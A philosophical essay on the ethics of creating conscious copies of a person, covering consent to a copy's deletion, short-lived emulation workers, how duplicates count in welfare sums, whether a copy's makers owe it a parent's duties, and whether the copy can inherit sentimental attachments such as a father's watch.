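Releasing yourself from a duty may not always be easy. Yuliya Kanygina describes Linda, a diabetic who eats cake after telling herself that a piece or two can't hurt. Kanygina argues that because Linda's decision is weak-willed or negligent, it does not release her from her duty to herself, which is why her later guilt seems appropriate. Muñoz also suggests that some duties, such as the duty not to kill, may be too important for anyone to waive for a trivial reason, although he admits he has no theory of why.

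His account explains that Ruth may bruise her own arm because the person who suffers the bruise has agreed to it. But when she orders the deletion of a copy that objects, the copy will suffer and has not agreed. Someone who insists that the copy is Ruth would have to say that Ruth both agrees and refuses. It is hard to see why the agreement should prevail, since the refusal comes from the one the laboratory will delete.

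### Consent before the scan

Suppose that, under one of the forms, the laboratory will delete the copy after a week. Ruth thinks it over and signs. The copy wakes, remembers signing, and says it has changed its mind.

Ruth's signature doesn't entitle the laboratory to delete the copy against its will, whether or not she and the copy are the same person. If they are different people, the copy never agreed to be deleted. If they are the same person, the copy did agree, but people can normally withdraw their consent, as a patient who has signed for an operation can still refuse it just before it begins.

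The laboratory might answer that Ruth also made a promise, which she can't withdraw by changing her mind. Perhaps the copy has inherited that promise and is breaking it. Even then, the laboratory may have no right to enforce it. A gambler who stakes his life on a card, loses and refuses to die also breaks his word, but the winner has no right to shoot him.

The laboratory might also say that it would never have made the copy without the agreement, and that a week of life is better than none. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider a similar argument about a conscious robot that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its builder would rather spend the money on a magazine, and he tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They reject his argument, saying that whoever makes such a being has a responsibility for it.

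How long the copy has lived affects what it loses if it dies. After ten minutes, it has ten minutes of memories that Ruth lacks. After a week, it may have made a friend at the laboratory, and after ten years it may have joined a cycling club and lost patience with pacifism. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, each with full memories of the past, and someone killing one of the five ten minutes later. To them, this seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split. They add that this might affect who should take on risky tasks, especially if the being planned the split in advance.

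This is a reason to think that deletion after ten minutes is less bad than deletion after ten years. But it doesn't give Ruth's signature any more authority over the copy at ten minutes than at ten years. The copy may also disagree that it has little to lose. It may be content that Ruth will carry on if it shares Parfit's view of survival, but if it agrees with Otsuka, it will expect to die, because it won't become the woman at home.

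### Copies that work for an hour

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy in which people routinely make short-lived copies of themselves. Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. At the start of a working day, an em can make "spurs", copies that end or retire before the day is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the spur's own time. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although they give up the chance to learn from the job. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

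Suppose Ruth's copy spends an hour on her tax return and the laboratory then deletes the copy. "Choosing not to remember" describes someone who takes one of Parfit's memory-erasing sleeping pills well. But Ruth hasn't forgotten an hour, because she spent that time doing something else, and the copy that worked on her taxes never wakes up. We can call this forgetting only if we assume either that Ruth and the copy are one person or that it doesn't matter whether they are.

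A spur might still accept being ended. It remembers deciding, an hour earlier, to make a copy for exactly this job, and if it doesn't object at the end, nobody has to override its wishes. How much this acceptance matters depends on who becomes an em. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis depends on this, and that we would copy "the most robot-like people" and treat them as slaves. If employers choose people because they don't mind ending, their acceptance is poor evidence that ending does them no harm.

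Hanson's ems can also retire and run slowly instead of being deleted. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. If Ruth's copy cost $100 a month at normal speed, it would cost about ten cents a month at a thousandth of that speed. About six weeks would pass in the laboratory for every hour that the copy experienced. A copy might dislike this because its friends would age much faster than it would. But if a copy refuses deletion and keeping it running costs so little, it is hard to justify deleting it to save money.

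### Promises, debts and restored backups

A copy that inherits Ruth's memories may also inherit her commitments. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) explores this with Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a yearly backup. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later technicians install her March backup in a new robot body. The restored Shriya feels as if she fell asleep in March, and she will have to retake her knitting course.

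The restored Shriya keeps Shriya's possessions. But in July Shriya promised to give some lectures in China. The restored Shriya doesn't remember promising and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go. If the backup were five years old, maybe she wouldn't have to, and if it dated from Shriya's childhood, presumably she wouldn't.

Crimes are more difficult. If Shriya committed one in July, the restored Shriya could argue that technicians could have installed the backup in a second body in March. That second Shriya would not have been responsible for what the first one did in July, and the only difference here is that the technicians waited. A reader of the essay replied that people could then commit crimes and escape punishment by returning to an earlier backup. Deterrence is a good reason to hold restored people liable, but it doesn't settle whether they are guilty.

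The argument about a second body also applies to the lectures. If it succeeds, the July promise itself does not bind the restored Shriya. She may still have a reason to go, because she has taken over Shriya's home and savings and the people in China have nobody else to ask.

Ruth's case differs because she is still there. If she promises after the scan to drive a friend to the airport, that promise doesn't bind the copy. It is less clear whether promises she made before the scan do. In a message to an online discussion group, Fabulich (2002) argued that whatever ties you to your past self's promises also ties you to your duplicates, so we can work out what duplicates owe each other without deciding whether they are the same person. This supports the view that Ruth and the copy both inherit her old promises. But it doesn't follow that they owe each other anything, because each is tied to the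 woman who made the promises and not to the other.

Suppose Ruth's old loan from her brother was for $600. If Ruth and her copy both inherit the debt, he can't collect $1,200, since he lent the money only once. It seems fair for Ruth to pay, because she kept the savings. If she had given the copy half of them, he could reasonably ask each for $300.

A promise to the copy may change in character after the scan. Suppose that just before it, Ruth vows that whoever wakes as the copy can have her father's watch on Sundays. She is then the only person who could receive the promise, so Singer would call it a mere resolution. If Muñoz is right, it binds her until someone releases her. Once the copy wakes, it remembers both making the vow and receiving it, and it can reasonably say that Ruth can no longer cancel the vow alone.

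### Deleting one copy of many

Some people think that killing a copy is less serious because others remain. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from duplicability, which holds that AIs may deserve less concern than humans because people can back them up and replace them. They reply that the objection can't apply to all AIs, because it should be possible to make one as unique and fragile as a human. They accept that duplicability would probably affect what we owe to AIs that can be duplicated. But it could make a death more serious as well as less. If an eighty-year-old woman has ten years left and her artificial twin has a thousand, the twin arguably loses more by dying.

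The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a strong version of the idea that duplicates matter less. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". He thinks the loss is worse if the thing was valuable, took a long time to create or is hard to replace. Deleting a copy of an emulated brain is, in his view, at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from them. He would prosecute the deletion of the last copy as murder. He counts it as an advantage that we can apply this rule without knowing whether emulations are conscious.

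By Aaronson's standard, how bad it is to delete the copy depends largely on the laboratory's backups. If the laboratory keeps the original scan, it can start a new copy, which would wake believing that it had just signed the form. The loss would be whatever the deleted copy had lived through since its last backup, whether a week or ten years. But Aaronson explains the wrong of murder by what society loses. Killing a hermit whose thoughts nobody else will ever learn would still wrong him, even though society would lose little. If the copy is conscious, it too can object on its own behalf, even if the world can easily replace it.

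In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) asks whether repeating a life adds any value. He imagines running the life of a woman called Alice many times on isolated computers, with every detail the same. He distinguishes two intuitions. "Replication futility" is the view that running her life many times is worth no more than running it once, and "replication inferiority" is the view that it is worth less than running the lives of as many different people. Kent is drawn to the second, weaker view. He might be happy to have an extra year of life in an emulation, but he would feel at best muted gratitude for exact repeats of it.

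Kent argues that if a second identical Alice adds nothing, she can't add much just because she briefly sees a slightly different shade of red. Ruth's copies would differ more than this, since they would wake in separate rooms and talk to different people. Kent is also asking which lives are worth creating. Once a copy exists and has a toothache, its pain is no less because 999 others have one too.

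### When one claim becomes a thousand

If each copy counts separately, people could gain an advantage by making more of them. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million copies on 1 November. Each copy applies for unemployment benefit and receives a cookie, then votes the next day. On 3 November they merge into one being that has a million cookies and has cast a million votes.

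In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan show that claims could multiply even before anyone splits. Their argument concerns multiple occupancy, a theory that David Lewis and others use to explain fission. On this theory, if one woman seems to become two, there were two people all along, sharing a body and every experience until they separated. Each later person can then be identical to an earlier one without being identical to the other.

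Briggs and Nolan imagine six diners sharing a pie. The first sixth gives a diner 32 units of enjoyment and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One diner announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If multiple occupancy is true, a hundred people are already sitting in her chair. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 units between them, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximise the total welfare of all people should therefore give her the whole pie, even if she will have forgotten it by the time she divides.

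The same reasoning would let Ruth take medicine from her brother. Suppose she has a mild headache, he has a migraine, and they have one tablet. Tomorrow the laboratory will scan her and make 999 copies, so multiple occupancy implies that a thousand people have her headache today, and their combined relief could outweigh his.

| | Ruth takes the tablet | Her brother takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for each person | 1 | 100 |
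| People who get relief, if multiple occupancy is true | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total relief, counting people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total relief, counting each experience once | 1 | 100 |

The last row follows Briggs and Nolan's suggested remedy, which is to measure the welfare of person-stages, or short stretches of a person's life, instead of adding up people. Ruth's headache is one stretch of pain however many people share it, so her brother gets the tablet. If a thousand separate copies have headaches tomorrow, those still count as a thousand. A drawback is that simply adding up stages would make a life that starts badly and ends well equal to one with the same moments in reverse order, and many people think the first life is better.

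If we count each resulting person separately, division can also increase total welfare while harming everyone involved. Briggs and Nolan describe a dying patient whose doctor has a machine that divides people and leaves them in chronic pain. Suppose the patient's whole life would be worth 100 units without the machine, and that after one division each of the two resulting people has a life worth 55. The total rises to 110, so someone who maximises total welfare must approve, although both people would have been better off if the doctor had not used the machine.

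### Choosing for more than one future

Before the scan, Ruth might try to avoid these puzzles by asking only what is best for her. Jacob Ross argues in *Divided We Fall* (2014) that fission also raises problems for this kind of self-interest. Noonan (2023) sets out Ross's argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. It concerns Clive, a man who has known nothing but torture. Clive can have an operation that replaces half of his brain with a duplicate, after which he will suffer ten more years of torture. Or he can divide into two people, Lefty and Righty, one of whom will suffer ten years of torture and the other nine. Clive seems to have no good reason to divide, since this only adds another victim.

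Ross then adds a coin toss to decide whether Lefty or Righty gets the shorter torture. Each now has an even chance of nine or ten years, an average of 9.5. If Clive will be one of them, he can apparently expect half a year less torture by dividing. Ruth could reason the same way if she faced ten days of pain after the scan and the laboratory offered to make a copy that would suffer for only nine. It would then seem to be in her interest to create someone else who would also suffer.

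Noonan defends multiple occupancy in reply. On this view, if Clive is going to divide, two people are already there, and neither can single himself out by thinking "I". They know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can ask which he will be. So nobody faces an average of 9.5 years, and dividing adds a victim without making anyone better off. After the operation, the one with nine years ahead can think about himself alone, and Noonan allows that he then has a selfish reason to be glad about the division.

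This defence of self-interest depends on the claim that two people were in Clive's body from the start, which Noonan admits many philosophers doubt. If he is right, and if a scan divides people as surgery does, then two people signed the laboratory's form, and both agreed that the laboratory would delete one of them. People who draw lots make a similar agreement, and we might hold the loser to it if the stakes were low. But someone drawing lots can ask beforehand how likely he is to lose, and the copy could not have asked this about itself until it woke up.

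## Whether making a copy brings a parent's duties

Ruth and the copy may never agree about whether they are one person, but neither can deny that the copy exists because somebody ran a machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making a being creates special duties to it. Their argument concerns what they call human-grade AI, which reasons as broadly as a human being and has a similar capacity for joy and suffering. The conscious copy fits that description. The argument runs roughly as follows:

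1. A being with a mind like a human's deserves at least the consideration that we owe a human stranger.
2. Anyone who intentionally brings such a being into existence takes on responsibility for its welfare, especially if he also decides what it will be like.
3. People do not ordinarily have that responsibility for strangers.
4. So the maker owes the being more than he would owe a human stranger.

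The maker must either support the being or send it into the world with "a fair shot" at a satisfactory life, and he must not give it a nature that dooms it to pointless misery. Someone who buys and launches such a being, or adopts it from a previous caretaker, takes on similar burdens. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the maker to an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties usually seem too weak. A parent's duties are the closest match when the being could not survive without its maker's support and he shapes its character as it grows. If he runs the simulated world it lives in, and can adjust its moods or cause an earthquake there, his position is more like a god's.

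Copying complicates premise 2. An engineer who designs a mind from scratch might decide how cheerful it will be, but nobody at the laboratory decided that the copy would be a pacifist or want to swim before breakfast. The technicians copied the character Ruth had developed over fifty years, and she had chosen only some of it. It is therefore easier to say who is responsible for the copy's existence than for its character.

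### The robot and the boat

The builder who preferred a magazine to his robot is making what Schwitzgebel and Garza call the objection from existential debt. He would never have built the robot if he had known he would be paying $10 a month forever. The robot could exist only on his terms, so he thinks it has nothing to resent. People could defend eating humanely raised meat in the same way, by saying that a steer has a happy life on a green hillside and that the rancher would not have bred it without planning to slaughter it.

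Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they think the robot is more like a child. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They too would have stayed childless if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this plainly odious. The boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, but that doesn't entitle them to end it. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that making a human-grade AI is about as significant and irrevocable a decision as having a child.

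The builder wrongly treats making the robot and ending it as a single choice. On the boy's ninth birthday, his parents are choosing between a boat and a living child, and what they would have done ten years earlier makes no difference to what he loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017) reports an argument that donors do not harm the children they help create, as long as those children have lives worth living. Even if that is right and the boy can't complain about being born, he can still object to his parents choosing a boat over his life.

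However, the example does not show that parents owe their son more than other people do, because a neighbour who killed him for a boat would also be a murderer. The story shows a special obligation only if we change it so that Ana and Vijay merely stop paying for his food and clothes. We would blame them for that, but nobody blames the neighbour for never having paid for these things.

Similarly, suppose the robot's builder stops paying for its upkeep instead of smashing it. If upkeep cost $10 a month, ordinary kindness might require anyone who knew about the robot to pay. If it cost $1,000 a month, hardly anyone would expect a stranger to pay, but many parents spend that much on a child. So Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument matters most when a copy is expensive to maintain. Whether its maker must then pay, as a parent must, depends on why parents have to pay.

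### Four possible parents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* compares several accounts of what makes someone a parent. On genetic accounts, she is a parent because the child derives genetically from her. On causal accounts, it is because her actions brought the child into existence, and on voluntarist accounts, because she accepted the role. The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains our duties to friends and family mainly by the history we share with them.

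Four parties might owe the copy a parent's care. The first is Ruth, whose case has two versions: either she asked for the copy, or the company that owns the laboratory scanned her in her sleep. The second is the company, which ran the machine. The third could be a thief who stole the file of Ruth's scan and started a copy on his own computer, hoping to learn her bank password. The fourth could be Omar, a retired teacher who adopted a copy that its maker gave up. The table shows whether each has a parent's duties when the copy wakes or, in Omar's case, when he takes it in.

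| | It derives from you | You caused it to exist | You accepted the role | You share a history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who asked for it | Yes | Yes | Only if she agreed to look after it | Not yet |
| Ruth, scanned in her sleep | Yes | No | No | Not yet |
| The company | No | Yes, unless Ruth takes over its duties | Only as far as it agreed | Not yet |
| The thief | No | Yes | No | Not yet |
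| Omar | No | No | Yes | Not yet, but it will grow |

The first column extends the genetic account to make you a parent of anyone whose mind comes from yours, since a copy that runs on a computer has no genes. If the laboratory grew the copy a body from Ruth's cells, it would be genetically her identical twin, so its genetic parents would be her mother and father.

Some defend the genetic account by arguing that parents own the genetic material from which their child develops. Critics reply that if people own themselves, the child owns itself too. This reply is especially strong against Ruth, because her copy could repeat word for word any reason she gave for owning her mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza also deny that legal ownership of a being like us reduces what we owe it, and compare the suggestion to slavery.

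*Parenthood and Procreation* describes a man, Bruce, who stores sperm before a risky medical treatment. The sperm bank confuses it with a donor's, and a woman named Bessie uses it to have a child. People disagree about whether Bruce has any parental responsibility, but many are inclined to say he has none. The Ruth who slept through the scan had far more influence than Bruce on what the new person is like, but she did even less to bring that person into existence, since Bruce at least went to the sperm bank. If Bruce owes Bessie's child nothing, then the copy's mind coming from Ruth's is a poor reason to give her a parent's duties.

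### Causing someone to exist

Causal accounts explain why a man whose contraception failed still has to support the child. In the philosopher James Nelson's version, people are responsible for a result if their free actions were sufficient to produce it and close to it in the chain of causes. The thief meets both conditions, but Ruth meets neither because she was asleep in the scanner and did nothing.

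Causal theories of parenthood face a difficulty because many people help to cause any child, including the friend who introduced the couple and the doctor who fertilised the egg. A copy's causes could include the technicians, the engineer who designed the scanner and even Ruth's schoolteachers, whose lessons the copy remembers. Jason Hanna offers causal theorists a reply in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation*. Someone who acts for another person, much as an employee does, is not responsible for the result if she has reasonable assurance that the other person will meet the obligations. If a factory worker's job produces waste and her employer breaks his promise to clean it up, she has no special duty to clean it up herself.

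Hanna's exception would excuse the company in only some cases. Suppose Ruth asks for a copy, shows that she can afford it and undertakes to support it. The company then acts for her, as a fertility clinic acts for a couple, and the main responsibility is hers. If the laboratory will delete the copy after a week under the terms of the form, the company has no assurance that anyone will look after it. If the company scanned Ruth in her sleep, it wasn't acting for anyone else, so it can't pass the responsibility on.

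Rivka Weinberg bases parental responsibility on the control of hazardous materials. The owner of a pet lion is liable for the damage it does, however carefully he locked the cage. Weinberg thinks eggs and sperm are hazardous too, because they can combine to make a needy person. Anyone who voluntarily uses them must care for any resulting child, even if he took precautions.

Weinberg compares sperm to a dangerous possession, such as a lion, and the comparison suits scan files well. A sperm needs an egg and a womb to produce a person, whereas one scan file could produce a thousand people within days. If a thief stole a file from a company and ran it, he would be responsible for the copy under Weinberg's theory because he chose to run it. The company may be liable as well, even if its security was excellent, just as a lion's owner is still responsible if the lion gets past good locks.

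But someone can be liable for a hazard without taking on a parent's duties. If the lion bites the postman, its owner has to pay the hospital bill, but he doesn't have to care for the postman as a parent would. *Why Gametes are not Like Enriched Uranium* makes a related objection to Weinberg. Even if eggs and sperm are hazardous, not everyone who makes a person from them necessarily acquires full parental responsibility. They may owe only what the philosopher Elizabeth Brake calls procreative costs, which cover a minimum level of care. Bernard Prusak doubts that these costs fall far short of a parent's duties. He thinks that someone who creates a child may also owe the child love and help in becoming content with his condition.

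### Agreeing to look after someone

Brake herself thinks people become parents only by accepting the role. A parent's duties are extensive and vary from one society to another, so she thinks it would be unfair if people acquired them involuntarily. Her view explains Omar's position well, because he has agreed to look after the copy even though he had nothing to do with its creation.

Critics object that voluntarism excuses anyone who creates a child without wanting one. The thief could say he only wanted the password. Brake can answer that the thief still owes procreative costs, and may have to pay them without gaining any say in the copy's life. The philosopher David Archard gives the example of an estranged, abusive parent who must support a child but has no parental rights. Likewise, the copy could take the thief's money and refuse to stay on his computer.

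Joseph Millum begins *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?* (2008) with accidental fathers, men who conceived a child despite taking every precaution expected of them. General principles about responsibility suggest that these men should have lighter duties than other fathers, but in practice we give them the same ones. Millum resolves this by arguing that social conventions determine which voluntary acts count as taking on a parent's duties. Where everyone understands that having sex may make you a parent, a man can take on those duties by having sex, even if he doesn't want a child.

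No such convention covers brain scans. When Ruth signs the form, she may think she is agreeing to support the copy for life, or only to undergo an hour-long scan. On Millum's view, the company should find out which she means before it scans her. It could also state in the form what she is agreeing to.

### Sharing a history

Nina Brewer-Davis sets out Kolodny's theory in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*. Kolodny imagines two travellers who receive the same help. One gets it from a series of people along the road, and he thanks each one, repays what he owes and moves on. The other gets it all from a single companion, and by the end of the journey he has an open-ended reason to care about that companion.

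When the copy wakes, it has no such history with anyone, and its first friend may be someone other than Ruth. Kolodny also recognises a looser tie of solidarity between people with a common past, such as people who went to the same school. The copy remembers Ruth's school, although it never went there. Their shared memories might give them a reason to stick up for each other, but former classmates don't owe each other lifelong support.

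Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why separate encounters should matter, since a friendship can grow out of coffee breaks that are each trivial. She thinks the encounters matter because the people in them influence each other, which connects them psychologically. By her standard, a technician who has argued with the copy every night for a year has a stronger tie to it than Ruth, who has not influenced it since the scan.

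Shared history could explain why Omar can't decently drop the copy after ten years, though not who has to pay for its electricity on the first night. But Kolodny and others think that egg and sperm donors should remain open to a relationship with their biological children, even though they needn't form one. If the company copied Ruth while she slept and the copy later wrote to her, the same modest duty might require her to answer.

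More than one of these explanations may be right. *Parenthood and Procreation* mentions pluralist accounts, on which causing a child to exist and agreeing to care for it could each be enough. The thief would then have duties because he ran the file, and Omar because he took the copy in. If the thief disappeared and nobody adopted the copy, the burden of caring for it might fall on everyone. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's AIs share responsibility for the harm.

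Adoption also raises the question of whether Ruth can hand over her duty completely. The philosopher Reuven Brandt distinguishes transferring a duty from delegating it. Parents who send a daughter to school have only delegated her education, so they must act if she isn't learning to read. Likewise, if Ruth has only delegated her duty to Omar, she must step in when he goes bankrupt. Weinberg thinks that parents can't transfer some duties at all. For example, they can't fulfill their duty to attend a child's music recital by sending strangers. That argument is weaker for a fifty-year-old copy, which may not want this kind of attention from Ruth.

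### How a copy differs from a child

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists what the makers of conscious AI have in common with parents: they bring someone into existence without consent, shape the basic features of its mind and are responsible for its circumstances. Only the last clearly applies to the copy's makers. If Ruth agreed to the scan, the copy remembers agreeing, though remembering is not the same as having agreed. The laboratory also reproduced a character that already existed rather than shaping a new one.

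The copy also wakes up as an adult. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that the comparison with a parent is weaker if a being is capable of mature judgment from birth. Much of what parents do is upbringing, such as teaching a child to talk or making her wear a coat, and the copy already has an adult's abilities. Some accounts of parenthood are mainly about who may bring a child up. On labour-based accounts, it is whoever has carried or raised the child, and on child-centred accounts, it is whoever would serve the child's interests. The copy doesn't need bringing up, and it can say for itself where it would be best off.

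A copy's maker may owe it support even though parents' duty to support a child usually ends when the child grows up. A young woman who leaves home at eighteen has normally had a good deal of help by then. The copy has Ruth's education but no money, no legal identity and no computer of its own to run on. Causal theorists sometimes say that parents owe their child a remedy because they have put it in a needy position. The copy is needy too, although its needs are narrower than a baby's.

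They may also be cheaper to meet. If the copy costs $10 a month to run, like the robot, it needs $120 a year. An investment of $4,000 earning 3 per cent a year after inflation would cover that indefinitely, whereas few parents could meet their duties to a child with a single payment of that size.

Ruth may not need to pay for the copy's upkeep if it can earn $500 a month by correcting proofs. Schwitzgebel and Garza think employment could be a suitable model when a being can survive independently and willingly enters the arrangement. But whoever owned the computer could still switch the copy off or keep its wages. Unlike an employee, the copy couldn't leave after a quarrel, so the owner's position would be closer to a god's than a boss's. The copy therefore needs something from its maker besides money, such as ownership of the machine it runs on or the right to move to another.

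### Storing the copy

If nobody can pay, the company could stop the copy and save its exact state. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish this kind of off-switch from a kill-switch, which destroys the system. They say that on many leading theories of identity, an artificial system survives suspension as long as its state is preserved. Digital systems work in clock cycles and constantly pause for tiny intervals, so switching one off only makes a pause longer than usual.

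Alexander and Simon discuss how US law could deal with dangerous AIs that had rights. They compare suspension to quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's liberty to protect the public, and they would subject it to periodic or continual review. Saving $10 a month does not protect the public. Ana and Vijay would have done something much less terrible if they had put their son into a harmless sleep for twenty years to pay for the boat, but he would still have been nine when he woke, and his friends would have been nearly thirty.

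Storage makes more sense as a stopgap, for example if Omar dies and finding someone else takes a year. The copy might also choose storage. It could ask the company to wake it when engineers have built a body that can swim. Since the copy is an adult, its maker would have good reason to agree.

A stored copy has a future only if someone will restart it. If the company stores the file and forgets about it, the copy loses as much as it would by deletion, although someone could still restart it. A maker who stores a copy because the money has run out should therefore arrange who will restart it and when, and who will pay for the electricity afterwards.

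### What the duty covers

Ana and Vijay's son has a claim to go on living and to have enough to live on. A copy that can enjoy its life and make plans has a similar interest in both. A duty to keep the copy a pacifist or a swimmer is much harder to derive.

The requirement not to build misery into a being can count against reproducing a trait. Suppose Ruth has had insomnia since her thirties, and the company can leave it out of her copy. If Ruth agrees, the company has a reason to leave it out for the copy's welfare, though doing so would make the copy less faithful to her. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't endorse always trying to maximise intelligence or moral character, so their view doesn't require the company to improve on her other traits.

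Swimming is a harder case. If the copy runs on a computer and has neither a body nor a simulated lake, its maker has given it a longing to swim that it can't satisfy, and he owes it something because of that trait. He could simulate a lake or, if the copy asked, weaken the longing. Only the lake would preserve the habit, but the copy's complaint is about frustration, and either remedy would address that. The copy should choose, since it has to live with the result.

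Parents are in much the same position. A father who encouraged his daughter to play the violin may have to drive her to lessons while she wants them, but he has not failed her if she quits at fourteen. Even on Prusak's demanding view, that parents owe their children love and help in becoming content, among other things, he would not have to keep her playing.

A defender of the copy's traits might reply that some of them matter more than a hobby. A company that made a pacifist copy and set it to work designing missiles could hardly say it had given the copy a fair start. But the copy would be objecting to being forced to act against its conscience. The company could meet that objection by letting it do other work, without ensuring that it remained a pacifist.

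### Making no copies at all

Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick think nobody should take on these duties in the first place. Their *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025) replies to *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), in which Iglesias, Earp and colleagues conclude that a digital duplicate of a person might achieve some of the aims of living longer, even if the person did not literally survive.

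Häyry and Sukenick are antinatalists, who believe that people should not have children. They had already examined the familiar arguments for that view in *Imposing a Lifestyle* and found none convincing. Those arguments appeal to the poor quality of human life, the risk of an intolerable one, the child's lack of consent, or an asymmetry between good and bad. Their new argument concerns what parents impose on children after birth. They have also argued that parents can make their children's lives meaningful only by instilling an outlook in them before the children can make up their own minds.

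It is unclear how this argument applies to a conscious copy. The maker imposes a complete way of life on it all at once, and it has no childhood in which to rebel. Yet the copy seems to remember reading about conscientious objectors as a young woman, arguing with her friends and deciding that the objectors were right. If it still finds the objectors' reasons convincing, it may feel no more imposed upon than Ruth does. An antinatalist could reply that Ruth weighed those reasons and the copy merely woke up with her conclusion.

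The argument from risk also changes. A couple who conceive can't know whether their child will be glad to be alive. Ruth has been glad to be alive for fifty years, which is good evidence about someone with her temperament, but weaker evidence about whether her copy would like living on a company's computer.

One can also object to making some copies without objecting to having children. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that creates a conscious AI called Emma. The company does not plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. It can foresee that it will harm her by adjusting her, mostly for its own purposes rather than her benefit, and it may have to create and destroy many other versions of her along the way. None of this is typical of parents. A company that copied Ruth to get a cheap proofreader would resemble OpenMind.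 If Ruth wanted a companion and had put aside the $4,000, she would be more like someone who wants a child.

If Häyry and Sukenick are right, even this Ruth should not have asked for a copy, but she would still have to look after it. Similarly, a man who should not have been driving has as much duty as any other driver to help a cyclist he has knocked down, and probably more.

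## The sentimental attachments of a copy, and attachments to it

Looking after the copy would mean paying for its electricity and perhaps giving it a computer of its own. But the copy also wants to see Ruth's brother and to have her father's watch, which he gave her shortly before he died. Money can't buy a substitute for either. The copy seems to remember him pressing the watch into its palm, although the copy didn't exist then.

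### Why the watch matters

*Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2009) defines a thing as sentimentally valuable if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain facts about its past. For example, a relative, friend or lover may have owned it, used it or given it as a present, or someone may have acquired it during an important experience. There has to be affection at the start, so an employee who has only ever done business with his employer can't find sentimental value in the employer's old pen. But the value can outlast the affection. A café may still be special to two people who met there and have since divorced. *On Sentimental Value* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a grandmother's necklace, which would have no sentimental value if its owner had found it in a shop.

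This is hard to fit with G. E. Moore's influential theory that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, which implies that two exactly similar watches have the same intrinsic value. Christine Korsgaard pointed out that being valuable for its own sake is different from being valuable because of its internal features, and Fletcher relies on her distinction. Ruth can value the watch for its own sake even though she would not care about it if her father had never worn it.

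Fletcher argues that a keepsake is not only a means to something else, such as pleasant memories, because people refuse to exchange keepsakes for things that would give them slightly more pleasure. They might give one up for an enormous amount of pleasure but could reasonably regret the loss, whereas a man who swaps a ten-dollar note for a twenty has nothing to regret. People also keep things that make them sad, such as a dead husband's coat, knowing they would be less unhappy without them.

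The laboratory could offer the copy an exact duplicate of the watch, scratches included. Ruth would not accept this as a replacement, and since the copy has her attachments, it probably wouldn't either. A watch can, however, be taken apart and remain the same watch. Parfit mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month, and when the repairer puts it together again, its owner still has the watch he received as a boy. That watch has its original parts, whereas no part of the laboratory's duplicate ever touched Ruth's father's wrist.

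The copy rejects a perfect duplicate of the watch because it lacks the right past, and Ruth's brother could reject the copy for the same reason. *Identity, relation r, and what matters* (1996) proposes that whenever we regard an object as irreplaceable, we do so because we regard some person as irreplaceable. If that is right, the copy wants the real watch because no duplicate of Ruth's father would do. The copy would then be inconsistent if it insisted that her brother treat it as a perfect substitute for Ruth. But it can still want the watch without claiming to be the person who received it.

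### Whether the copy's attachment is a mistake

The copy is probably wrong about who received the watch, but that doesn't make its attachment a mistake. Fletcher's example of a misplaced attachment is a man who treasures a book because a friend once read it, though the friend was indifferent to the book and the two never discussed it. Ruth's father, by contrast, loved his watch and wound it every night. When a technician explains the scan, the copy has to give up its belief that it received the watch, but the man it remembers did wear it. The woman in Lisbon, whose similar impression is a coincidence, has no such connection.

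A copy seems to inherit its sentimental attachments. People often treasure a medal that belonged to a great-grandfather they never met. Milligan (2013), in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, discusses a similar inheritance in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, where an ocean on a distant planet produces a living double of Kelvin's dead wife, Rheya. Milligan calls the double an heir to thoughts and feelings from a past not her own, and doubts that her feelings are false merely because she didn't acquire them in the usual way. But inheriting a feeling for something doesn't mean inheriting the thing itself. A woman may get her love of a house from her father even though the house belongs to her aunt.

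The copy could also develop an attachment of its own. If it had a body and wore the watch every Sunday for ten years, the watch would come to matter to it because of those Sundays too. Fletcher doubts that people can create sentimental value deliberately, since it seems to arise only when nobody is aiming at it. In any case, an attachment that takes years to grow can't be the copy's reason for asking for the watch on its first night.

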